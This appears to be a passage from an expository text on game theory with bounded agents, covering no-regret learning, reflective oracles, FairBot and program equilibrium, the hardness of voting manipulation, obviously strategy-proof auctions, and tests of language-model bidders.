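Linear swap regret considers only replacements that are linear functions of the player's strategy, so it leads to a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose total linear swap regret grows as d√T, and shows that for many strategy sets no algorithm can improve on this rate.

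### No such guarantee for Nash equilibrium

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts her play based on her own payoffs and everyone's actions, but not on the others' payoffs. Regret matching is uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule always leads to Nash equilibrium, even among games with exactly one. They consider rules under which mixed strategies change smoothly over time, and they don't assume that the players are rational.

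One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players stand in a circle, each chooses heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses heads with probability 1/2. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability shifts, since it has to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two probabilities stay at 1/2. A rule that leads to equilibrium must leave player 1's probability unchanged at this new equilibrium. Her own payoffs are the same in both games and her rule can't depend on player 3's, so it must also leave her probability unchanged at the same three probabilities in the original game.

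In the original game, then, if any one player drifts a little from 1/2 while the other two stay there, her rule doesn't pull her back. An equilibrium is stable only if small disturbances die out in every direction. The rates at which they die out add up to the sum of the players' pulls back towards 1/2, which is zero, so the disturbances can't all die out.

Uncoupled learners know their own payoffs and one another's strategies. That information is enough for Aumann and Brandenburger's rational players to be in Nash equilibrium, but not for uncoupled learners to reach it. Correlated equilibrium is easier to reach because it allows players to coordinate, and their shared history of play can coordinate them.

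The theorem does not rule out random search. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds are sure to reach a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if the game has one. Uncoupled rules also lead to Nash equilibrium in special families of games, such as two-person zero-sum games.

### Exploiting a learner

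The main objection to treating learners as a model of sensible play is that someone who knows their algorithm can exploit it. Many no-regret learners are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always play whichever action would have earned the most so far. The game below is adapted from a 2019 example by Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan. Rowena chooses the row and knows that Colin uses a mean-based program.

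| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Rowena plays Up for 500 rounds. Colin's program learns to play Left, which accumulates a total of 50. She then switches to Down. After 50 more rounds, Left's total has fallen to 0 and the program switches to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but it would have lost 500 in the first phase, and its total takes the remaining 450 rounds to recover. Rowena earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

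If Rowena instead had to announce a fixed mixture and Colin replied optimally, she could never average more than 0. He would choose Right only if she played Up at least half the time, and then Right would earn her nothing on average. Colin's program ends with a total of 0. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Right or always playing Middle, so it has no ordinary regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

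Vanishing swap regret protects a learner against manipulation. In the long run, an opponent can't average more than her Stackelberg payoff, the most she could get by publicly committing to a strategy to which the learner replies optimally. Hart and Mas-Colell's simple rule lacks this protection, since opponents who know it can keep the learner's regrets positive, but their stricter version has it. In games with too many plans for low swap regret to be feasible, Anagnostides and colleagues report that a weaker condition called profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient for this protection. The 2026 algorithm for linear swap regret meets this condition, so it protects learners in these games too.

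A learner's own user can also manipulate it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan (2022) studied people who tell a learning program their payoffs and let it play for them, and found that these users generally have an incentive to lie to their own programs. In chicken, if Row tells her program that her payoff from daring is always 10, the program dares in almost every round, Column's program learns to yield, and Row gets nearly 7 per round, the highest payoff in the game. Choosing what to tell the programs is itself a game of chicken, because if Column tells the same lie, both programs dare and both users get nothing.

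Low swap regret doesn't help Column here, because yielding is his best reply to an opponent who always dares, and 7 is Row's Stackelberg payoff. The problem disappears in a two-person zero-sum game, because a no-regret opponent holds Row to the value of the game in the long run, and an honest program already earns her that much. In other games, a platform that measures payoffs itself can stop users from misreporting them, but Row could still replace her learner with a program that always dares.

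## Players who reason about each other's reasoning

A learner responds to what others have already done. A more ambitious player tries to work out what her opponent will do, but the opponent may also be trying to work out what she will do. If both players are programs, they can't both succeed, even with unlimited computing time.

### Two would-be perfect predictors

In matching pennies, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins a dollar if the choices match, and Colin wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are deterministic programs with each other's source code. If Rowena's program chooses heads and Colin's predicts this, his chooses tails. But if hers predicts that, it also chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses heads. Assuming that it chooses tails leads to the same kind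 of contradiction, so the two programs can't both predict correctly and respond optimally.

If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, each ends up simulating the other's simulation of itself, and neither finishes. Binmore concluded that a universal machine can predict its opponents' behaviour, but can't do so perfectly while also taking part in the game. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish wouldn't help, because it couldn't in general predict programs that use the device themselves. (The Simplified Adversarial Offer produces a similar contradiction with only one agent.)

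### The grain of truth

The players could instead start out uncertain about each other and learn. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and see each other's actions. Each has a prior over the other's possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to her beliefs. If each prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses, the players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

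The proof works because a Bayesian can't keep being surprised by a strategy she considered possible. If Rowena initially gives a probability of 1/1000 to Colin's actual strategy, and that strategy is deterministic, then the probability she gives to his whole series of moves can never fall below 1/1000. She can therefore give his next move a probability of 1/2 or less in at most nine rounds, since ten such rounds would bring the probability of the series down to 1/1024 or less.

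The condition is hard to meet because Colin's strategy is a best response to his own beliefs about Rowena. The class of strategies that the players consider possible must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that meets this requirement for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no set round, which never defects first. Whatever a player's prior over these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This response is also in the class.

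Adding tit for tat means that a player's best response may fall outside this class. After both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating for a round in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return, but no strategy in the class goes back to cooperating before the opponent does.

Adding the missing best response doesn't solve the problem either, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If the analyst expands the class to include Rowena's best response, Colin's beliefs change, so his new best response may be outside the class. Adding his response then changes Rowena's beliefs, and so on.

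The class of all computable strategies is too large for a player with computable predictions to give every strategy in it positive probability. Suppose a program computes Rowena's predictions in matching pennies, and she always plays the side she thinks Colin is more likely to choose. Colin can run the same program and choose the other side. His strategy is computable, and it is a best response to hers because it wins every round. But she gives each of his moves a probability of at most 1/2, so her prior must give his whole strategy probability zero.

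John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty generally affects natural classes of strategies. According to Leike and colleagues, his theorems and later ones identify properties that no class with a grain of truth can have all at once.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues escape the contradiction with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can ask about other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle returns

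- 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p,
- 0 if M outputs 1 with probability less than p,
- either answer, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1 (yes), the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

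To choose an action in matching pennies, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + u(heads) − u(tails))/2,

where u is her expected payoff from each choice. She asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and plays heads if it returns 1. If Colin plays heads with probability q, Rowena's program outputs 1 with probability (1 + q − (1 − q))/2 = q. If she plays heads with probability r, Colin's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

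If q were above 1/2, Rowena would always play heads, so r would be 1. Colin would then always play tails, making q 0, which is a contradiction. Any q below 1/2, or any r other than 1/2, leads to a similar contradiction. Both players therefore choose each side half the time, using the oracle's randomness. Each asks the oracle one question instead of simulating the other, so they don't get stuck in a loop.

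In any finite game, players who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The construction shows how programs can best respond to one another without contradiction, but the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play. In chicken, Rowena dares and Colin yields under one oracle, and they do the reverse under another.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. The class contains every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help, including every ordinary computable strategy. With the oracle, a program can also compute a Bayesian's predictions about this class. It can compute a best response to those predictions too, because comparing two actions takes only one query. Colin's trick no longer works reliably, because when Rowena thinks heads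 and tails equally likely, the oracle can answer his question about her at random.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove Kalai and Lehrer's case, which they note the 2016 paper didn't prove. They show that in a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesian.

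Players who don't know what game they are in may never converge. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Rowena repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Colin always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. Each starts out almost certain that any other behaviour would bring a payoff of 0 forever, so neither tries anything else. They converge if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from her current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes her explore enough to correct mistaken initial beliefs like these.

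No program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", which means a program can keep revising its guess at each answer so that the guesses converge, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. So although these players avoid the contradiction, they are not bounded reasoners.

### Agents that also predict themselves

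The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each agent has a prior over "universes", which include the agent itself, so its choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If Rowena thinks that Colin will make the same choice as she does with probability s, she expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting. She cooperates if s is above 3/4, so she cooperates with an exact copy of herself, for which s = 1.

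A causal decision theorist would object that her choice has no effect on Colin's, and that defecting earns her 1 more whatever he does. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential calculation partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities of this kind. The disagreement is about what counts as a best response, so more computing power wouldn't settle it.

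Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction and offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use it too.

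### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

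This equilibrium is fragile because adding a comment to one copy, or rewriting it in another programming language, would make both programs defect (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*).

Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

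Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and that circularity might seem to make both searches fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem, from 1955, applies to proof systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves "if p is provable, then p is true" for any statement p, then it also proves p. Critch's version limits the length of the proofs.

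Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when both have budget k. FairBot's code ensures that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, and the proof system can prove this implication.

1. Choose a length g(k) much smaller than k. Construct a sentence ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences.
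2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof that short. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
3. The system can also verify the short proof, and so prove that ψ(k) has one. Combining this with step 2 gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than k characters if k is large enough.
4. By FairBot's guarantee, p(k) is then true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 establish that if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k). This is equivalent to ψ(k), so they amount to a proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Applying that general proof to one particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k it fits within g(k). Therefore ψ(k) does have a short proof, and p(k) is true.

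### How large the budget must be

Step 3 determines how fast the budget must grow. Let E(n) be the number of characters the system needs to prove that a given proof of n characters exists. As k increases, the budget must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system. If so, any budget that grows faster than log k is enough.

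Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a weaker bound for a specific system based on Peano arithmetic, with E(n) growing no faster than about n¹⁶. They checked in Lean that two FairBots still cooperate for all large enough k. Ignoring constants, however, k doesn't overtake (log₂ k)¹⁶ until about 3 × 10³², so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation at any practical budget, though the real threshold may be much lower.

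The budget limits the length of the proof but not the time spent searching for it. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. Duclaux and colleagues called the full search impractical, and worked out what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

Critch's result also covers programs with different code and different budgets, provided each cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that its opponent will cooperate. Here k is the program's own budget and ℓ is the length of its opponent's code. The allowance G is necessary because a proof about a longer program may have to be longer. If G grows fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once both budgets are above some threshold.

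Proving that a search fails can be harder than proving that it succeeds. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular other program, and cooperates unless it finds one. It cooperates with FairBot because the search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within its own budget that a search with the same budget will fail. Whether such a proof fits within the budget is tied to an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be, so nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates with this simple program or exploits it.

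### What changes, and for whom

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It is also the only correlated equilibrium, because a player told by a mediator to cooperate would always gain by disobeying. Two FairBots with large enough budgets get 2 each, instead of the 1 each from mutual defection. They form a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the players choose programs. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium of that game, so the theory adds cooperative outcomes without ruling out mutual defection.

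Accurate prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. Fallenstein and colleagues' players have an oracle that reveals how likely their opponents are to take each action, yet in this game they defect, because each treats the other's choice as fixed. FairBot's owner has a reason to choose a cooperative program because the opponent's program can read it and respond. (BRIAs can cooperate without reading each other's code.)

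The main objection is that players can rarely read each other's programs. People can't inspect one another's reasoning, firms keep their software secret, and a player might show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this last possibility removes the effect of transparency. If each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to her opponent but takes any action she likes, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

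They also simulated partial transparency with eight programs that receive only a signal about their opponent's identity. One set of programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a program with which they would cooperate. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about pairs of programs whose behaviour is still unknown.

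FairBots also need a shared proof system that can prove something useful about their code. This may be realistic for short programs written for the purpose. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games where the submitted programs are open to inspection. Such proofs are much less realistic for large neural networks, because nobody can yet derive their behaviour from their code. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that company bylaws and government constitutions can also serve as readable commitments, but people rarely write these precisely enough for anyone to prove what an organisation will do.

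## Voting rules and dominant strategies: Gibbard-Satterthwaite for bounded agents

A player with a dominant strategy doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more candidates can win, honesty is a dominant strategy for every voter only under a dictatorship. Limited reasoning can protect a voting rule from manipulation, because a voter may be unable to find the false ballot that would help her. But it can also undermine auctions and school admissions in which honesty is a dominant strategy, because participants may not realise this and misreport their preferences.

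### A rule that is hard to manipulate

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, studied a voting rule called second-order Copeland. Voters rank the candidates, and each candidate is compared with every other. A candidate wins a comparison if more voters rank her above her opponent than below, and the candidate with the most wins is elected. If candidates tie, each gets a score equal to the total number of wins of the opponents she beat, and the highest score wins. Chess federations use a similar method to break ties in tournaments.

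Suppose 42 voters have ranked seven candidates and only Vera has yet to vote. Cal and Dee are tied head-to-head. Every other head-to-head contest has a margin of two votes, so Vera can't change who wins it.

| Candidate | Has beaten | Wins so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dee, Eve, Flo, Gus | 4 |
| Ben | Ana, Cal, Eve, Flo | 4 |
| Cal | Ana, Flo | 2 |
| Dee | Ben, Gus | 2 |
| Eve | Cal, Dee, Flo | 3 |
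| Flo | Dee, Gus | 2 |
| Gus | Ben, Cal, Eve | 3 |

Vera wants Ben to win, and she prefers Dee to Cal. If she honestly ranks Dee above Cal, Dee has three wins. The candidates Ana has beaten then have 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 11 wins in total, and those Ben has beaten have 4 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 11. If alphabetical order settles any remaining tie, Ana wins the election. If Vera instead ranks Cal above Dee, Ben's total rises to 12, Ana's falls to 10, and Ben wins.

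Vera can find this ballot easily because only one contest is open, but many contests are open in the elections that Bartholdi and colleagues constructed for their proof. In those elections, the favourite is tied on wins with many rivals. Each rival has beaten three candidates who still have an open contest, and draws level with the favourite on the tie-break if all three win. So for each rival, the manipulator must make at least one of these three candidates lose. But each loss gives the opponent a win, which counts towards the tie-break of any rival who has beaten that opponent.

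Finding a successful ballot is equivalent to the logic problem 3-SAT, with an open contest for each variable and a rival for each clause. With 100 open contests, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of results. The problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find a successful ballot in every election, although counting the votes is easy.

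Most familiar rules lack this protection. Under plurality, the Borda count (which gives points for each place in a ranking) or ordinary Copeland, a voter who knows the other ballots can put her favourite first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that, under these rules, this greedy method finds a ballot that makes the favourite win whenever one exists. It can fail under second-order Copeland, because moving a candidate up can also help everyone who has beaten that candidate. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved that manipulation is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which many elections use.

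### How often a random lie succeeds

A problem can be hard in a few contrived cases and easy in nearly all others. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) therefore ask how often a random false ballot would succeed. They assume that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the other voters, and that one randomly chosen voter replaces her true ranking with a random one.

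The answer depends on a distance ε, the smallest share of all possible elections whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners. A useful bound has to take this distance into account, because a rule that is almost a dictatorship is almost impossible to manipulate. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended the result to more candidates for neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) then removed the neutrality condition and defined ε as the distance from the set of all rules that nobody can manipulate.

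The table gives lower bounds on the chance of success with n voters and k candidates. C and C′ are fixed positive numbers, and C is extremely small.

| Result | Rules covered | Random change to the ballot | Chance of success is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three candidates | A new ranking | Cε⁶/n |
| The same | Three candidates, neutral | A new ranking | C′ε²/n |
| Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel | Four or more candidates, neutral | Reshuffle four neighbouring candidates | ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴) |
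| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more candidates | Reshuffle four neighbouring candidates | ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸k¹⁶⁷) |

These bounds shrink as powers of n and k rather than exponentially, so no reasonable rule can make profitable lies exponentially rare when all rankings are equally likely. But they guarantee almost nothing for an election of ordinary size. With 100 voters, ten candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound for neutral rules is 10⁻⁵³ and the general bound is 10⁻³⁵⁹. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible bounds, and the true rates may be far higher.

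The reshuffles matter more in practice. A voter ranking ten candidates has 3,628,800 possible ballots, but at most 168 of them come from reordering four adjacent candidates in her true ranking. If she knows how the others have voted, a computer can try them all in a moment. If Cal and Dee are adjacent in Vera's ranking, her lie is even simpler, because she only has to swap them.

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness therefore guarantees only that no fast method will find a profitable lie in every election where one exists. It doesn't prevent manipulation in typical elections, or in elections with few candidates. With six candidates, for example, a voter can try all 720 rankings. Friedgut and colleagues mention that hardness might still be useful because real votes are far from uniformly random, and because perhaps only a small share of voters can ever find a profitable lie.

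The hardness results also assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. In a large election she doesn't, and this probably protects the rule from manipulation more than her limited computing power does. Under plurality, a single voter can change the result to her advantage in only one in √n of all possible elections with n voters, up to a constant factor. Hardness doesn't make honest voting optimal, because a voter who can't calculate her best ballot may still guess that a lie will help.

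### When honesty is best but doesn't look it

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Nadia values a painting at $40 and is considering bidding $50 to improve her chances.

| Highest rival bid | Her gain if she bids $40 | Her gain if she bids $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $10 |
| $45 | 0 | −$5 |
| $60 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $40 is at least as good in every row, and the same is true against any other bid. To see this, she has to compare the two columns one row at a time. If she thinks only about what each bid might bring, $50 looks tempting because it could win her the painting for almost nothing, while $40 could leave her without it.

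In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one left pays the price at which the second-last dropped out. Suppose Nadia values the item at $40 and plans to stay until the price reaches that value. At $30, she gets nothing if she leaves, and nothing at worst if she follows her plan. Above $40, she can't gain by staying and may lose money. At every price, the worst result of following her plan is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

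Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difference into a definition. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and every point I at which the two first call for different actions,

worst payoff from S after I ≥ best payoff from S′ after I,

where the worst and best are over everything the other players and chance might do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever her preferences.

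Li proved that agents who have trouble reasoning case by case can recognise a strategy as dominant exactly when it is obviously dominant. These agents know which results could follow each action, but in a second-price sealed-bid auction they can't infer that if a $50 bid would win a painting for $30, a $40 bid would too.

A second theorem connects simplicity with trust. Li proved that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve exactly the results a planner can achieve by making each participant only promises that she could catch the planner breaking. An auctioneer who has seen Nadia's sealed bid of $40 could invent a rival bid of $39. He could also invent rivals in a clock auction, but she would still never gain by leaving before the price reached $40.

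### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea on 144 people at Ohio State University, in groups of four, using three pairs of games. The two games in each pair should produce the same outcome, but only one is obviously strategy-proof. The first pair was the sealed auction and the clock auction. The second pair added a random surcharge of up to $3, which made both auctions unfamiliar. In the third pair, players received cash prizes in order of priority. In one game they picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came, and in the other they submitted a ranking of all four prizes beforehand.

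The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value in the auctions, and the share of prize games that did not end in the dominant-strategy outcome.

| Game | Rounds | Sealed bid or list | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
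| Prizes | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Prizes | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

All six differences are statistically significant, and they are large given that the winner of the ordinary auction would earn only about $4 on average if everyone bid honestly. Another 404 people played the prize game once, for stakes twelve times as high. When players submitted lists, 40% of the games ended wrongly, compared with 8% when they took turns. The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first. Level-k models can't explain these results, because a player who best responds to any belief will play a dominant strategy if she has one.

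### Misreporting in real markets

Most clearinghouses for jobs and school places use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to her first choice, and each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers, up to its capacity. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choices, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. Ranking programmes honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants.

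The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs, uses a version of deferred acceptance adapted for couples. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024), the chance that an applicant could gain by lying about their preferences is about 1 in 10,000, and the programme prominently advises honesty. Yet 17% of applicants in one survey said they had submitted a dishonest list. In an experiment that used the same procedure with money at stake, 23% of medical students who had recently been through the match submitted one.

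Some students appear to misreport their preferences even when a career depends on the result, a situation that surveys and experiments may not reflect. In Israel's match for graduate psychology degrees and Hungary's for undergraduate ones, some students ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, though the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. *The mechanism is truthful, why aren't you?* (2017), a review of evidence from several countries, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to expecting stronger competition.

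People may not report their preferences honestly even when told to. The Israeli match gave applicants a lecture proving that honesty was best, and some remained unconvinced. Participants also have reason to distrust such assurances. Before economists redesigned the American match, its organisers wrongly claimed that honesty was optimal for applicants, and Google once made the same mistake about its advertising auctions.

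### Why does the clock help?

Other experiments confirm that people bid more honestly in clock auctions, but cast doubt on Li's explanation. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) added a version in which people submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock carry it out. This auction isn't obviously strategy-proof, because people make their only decision before the clock starts. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang 2026) reports that it still removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction that shows when rivals leave. Letting people decide as the price rose, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12%, which wasn't statistically significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40%. Bidders in Li's ordinary clock auction could see how many rivals remained, so this information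 may explain part of the improvement he found.

Zhang's own explanation is that a clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. Bids of $40 and $41 give different results only if the highest rival bid falls between them, so Nadia only has to think about one case. Repeating this comparison leads her from any starting bid to the honest one.

Obvious dominance also misclassifies some games. A Sudoku puzzle with a prize for the solution is obviously strategy-proof, since every wrong answer pays nothing, but solving it may take an hour. Conversely, suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Choosing 10 is clearly best, but it isn't obviously dominant, because it could pay as little as 10 while choosing 0 could pay as much as 200. Li acknowledged that the definition ignores the difficulty of finding the right strategy.

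The evidence for turn-taking is stronger, though better play doesn't always lead to better results. Zhang cites an experiment by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov that compared two step-by-step ways of choosing objects in order of priority. The obviously strategy-proof one raised honest play from 75% to 98%, but participants received no better objects.

### Tests on language models

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran the auctions with four language models, in groups of three bidders with values from $0 to $49. With sealed bids, all four models bid below their values on average. With a clock, the average shortfall fell from $0.5 to $0.1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from $1.6 to $1.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from $3.3 to $0.5 for GPT-4o and from $5.3 to $0.3 for Gemma 3 27B. The clock didn't show when rivals left, so seeing them leave can't explain the improvement.

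Short explanations also helped. Telling the models in the sealed auction that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what she pays reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. In deferred acceptance, a reminder that a rejection only sends an applicant on to her next choice cut the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%. But asking the models to think about what their opponents would do, which is irrelevant to the best choice in a game with a dominant strategy, made their bids worse by $0.76 on average.

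People and models make different mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate that people's errors average 9.3% of the honest bid in a sealed second-price auction and 3.5% in a clock auction, compared with 10.7% and 0.8% for GPT-4o. In the sealed auction, about 80% of people's errors were overbids, whereas 92% of GPT-4o's were underbids.

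These are old models, and Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes. The average error of GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was below 1.4% in every sealed-bid auction with private values that Shah and colleagues tested. A simpler format probably matters much less for current models in auctions this small.

### What a designer can do

A designer who wants people to see that honesty is best can choose an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission used one to buy broadcasting rights from television stations. The software had to find channels for the remaining stations without interference, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million pairwise conflicts. Few bidders could have checked its calculations, but they didn't need to, because each station received falling offers and all it had to do was leave once the offer dropped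 below what its rights were worth to it.

Obvious strategy-proofness rules out many desirable outcomes. It is stricter than ordinary strategy-proofness, so voting rules that satisfy it are still subject to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version that works for every set of school priorities. Top trading cycles, a standard procedure for swapping goods without money, has no such version when there are three or more people. When several objects are for sale, obviously strategy-proof mechanisms may also fail to achieve the highest total value. But Li notes that if the objects are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism always achieves at least half of that value on average.

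In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed the weaker requirement that a rule have no obvious manipulations. A profitable lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of telling the truth, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of telling the truth. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) explains that an agent who can't reason case by case would recognise exactly these lies.

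The Boston mechanism, which some cities have used to assign school places, fails this test. Each school first admits children who ranked it first and considers others only if it still has room. Suppose Maya prefers school A to B and B to C, and has top priority at B. If she ranks them honestly and A rejects her, B may already be full, and she may end up at C. If she ranks B first, she is certain to get B. By contrast, *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) notes that many procedures related to deferred acceptance have no obvious manipulations, even when honesty isn't a dominant strategy.

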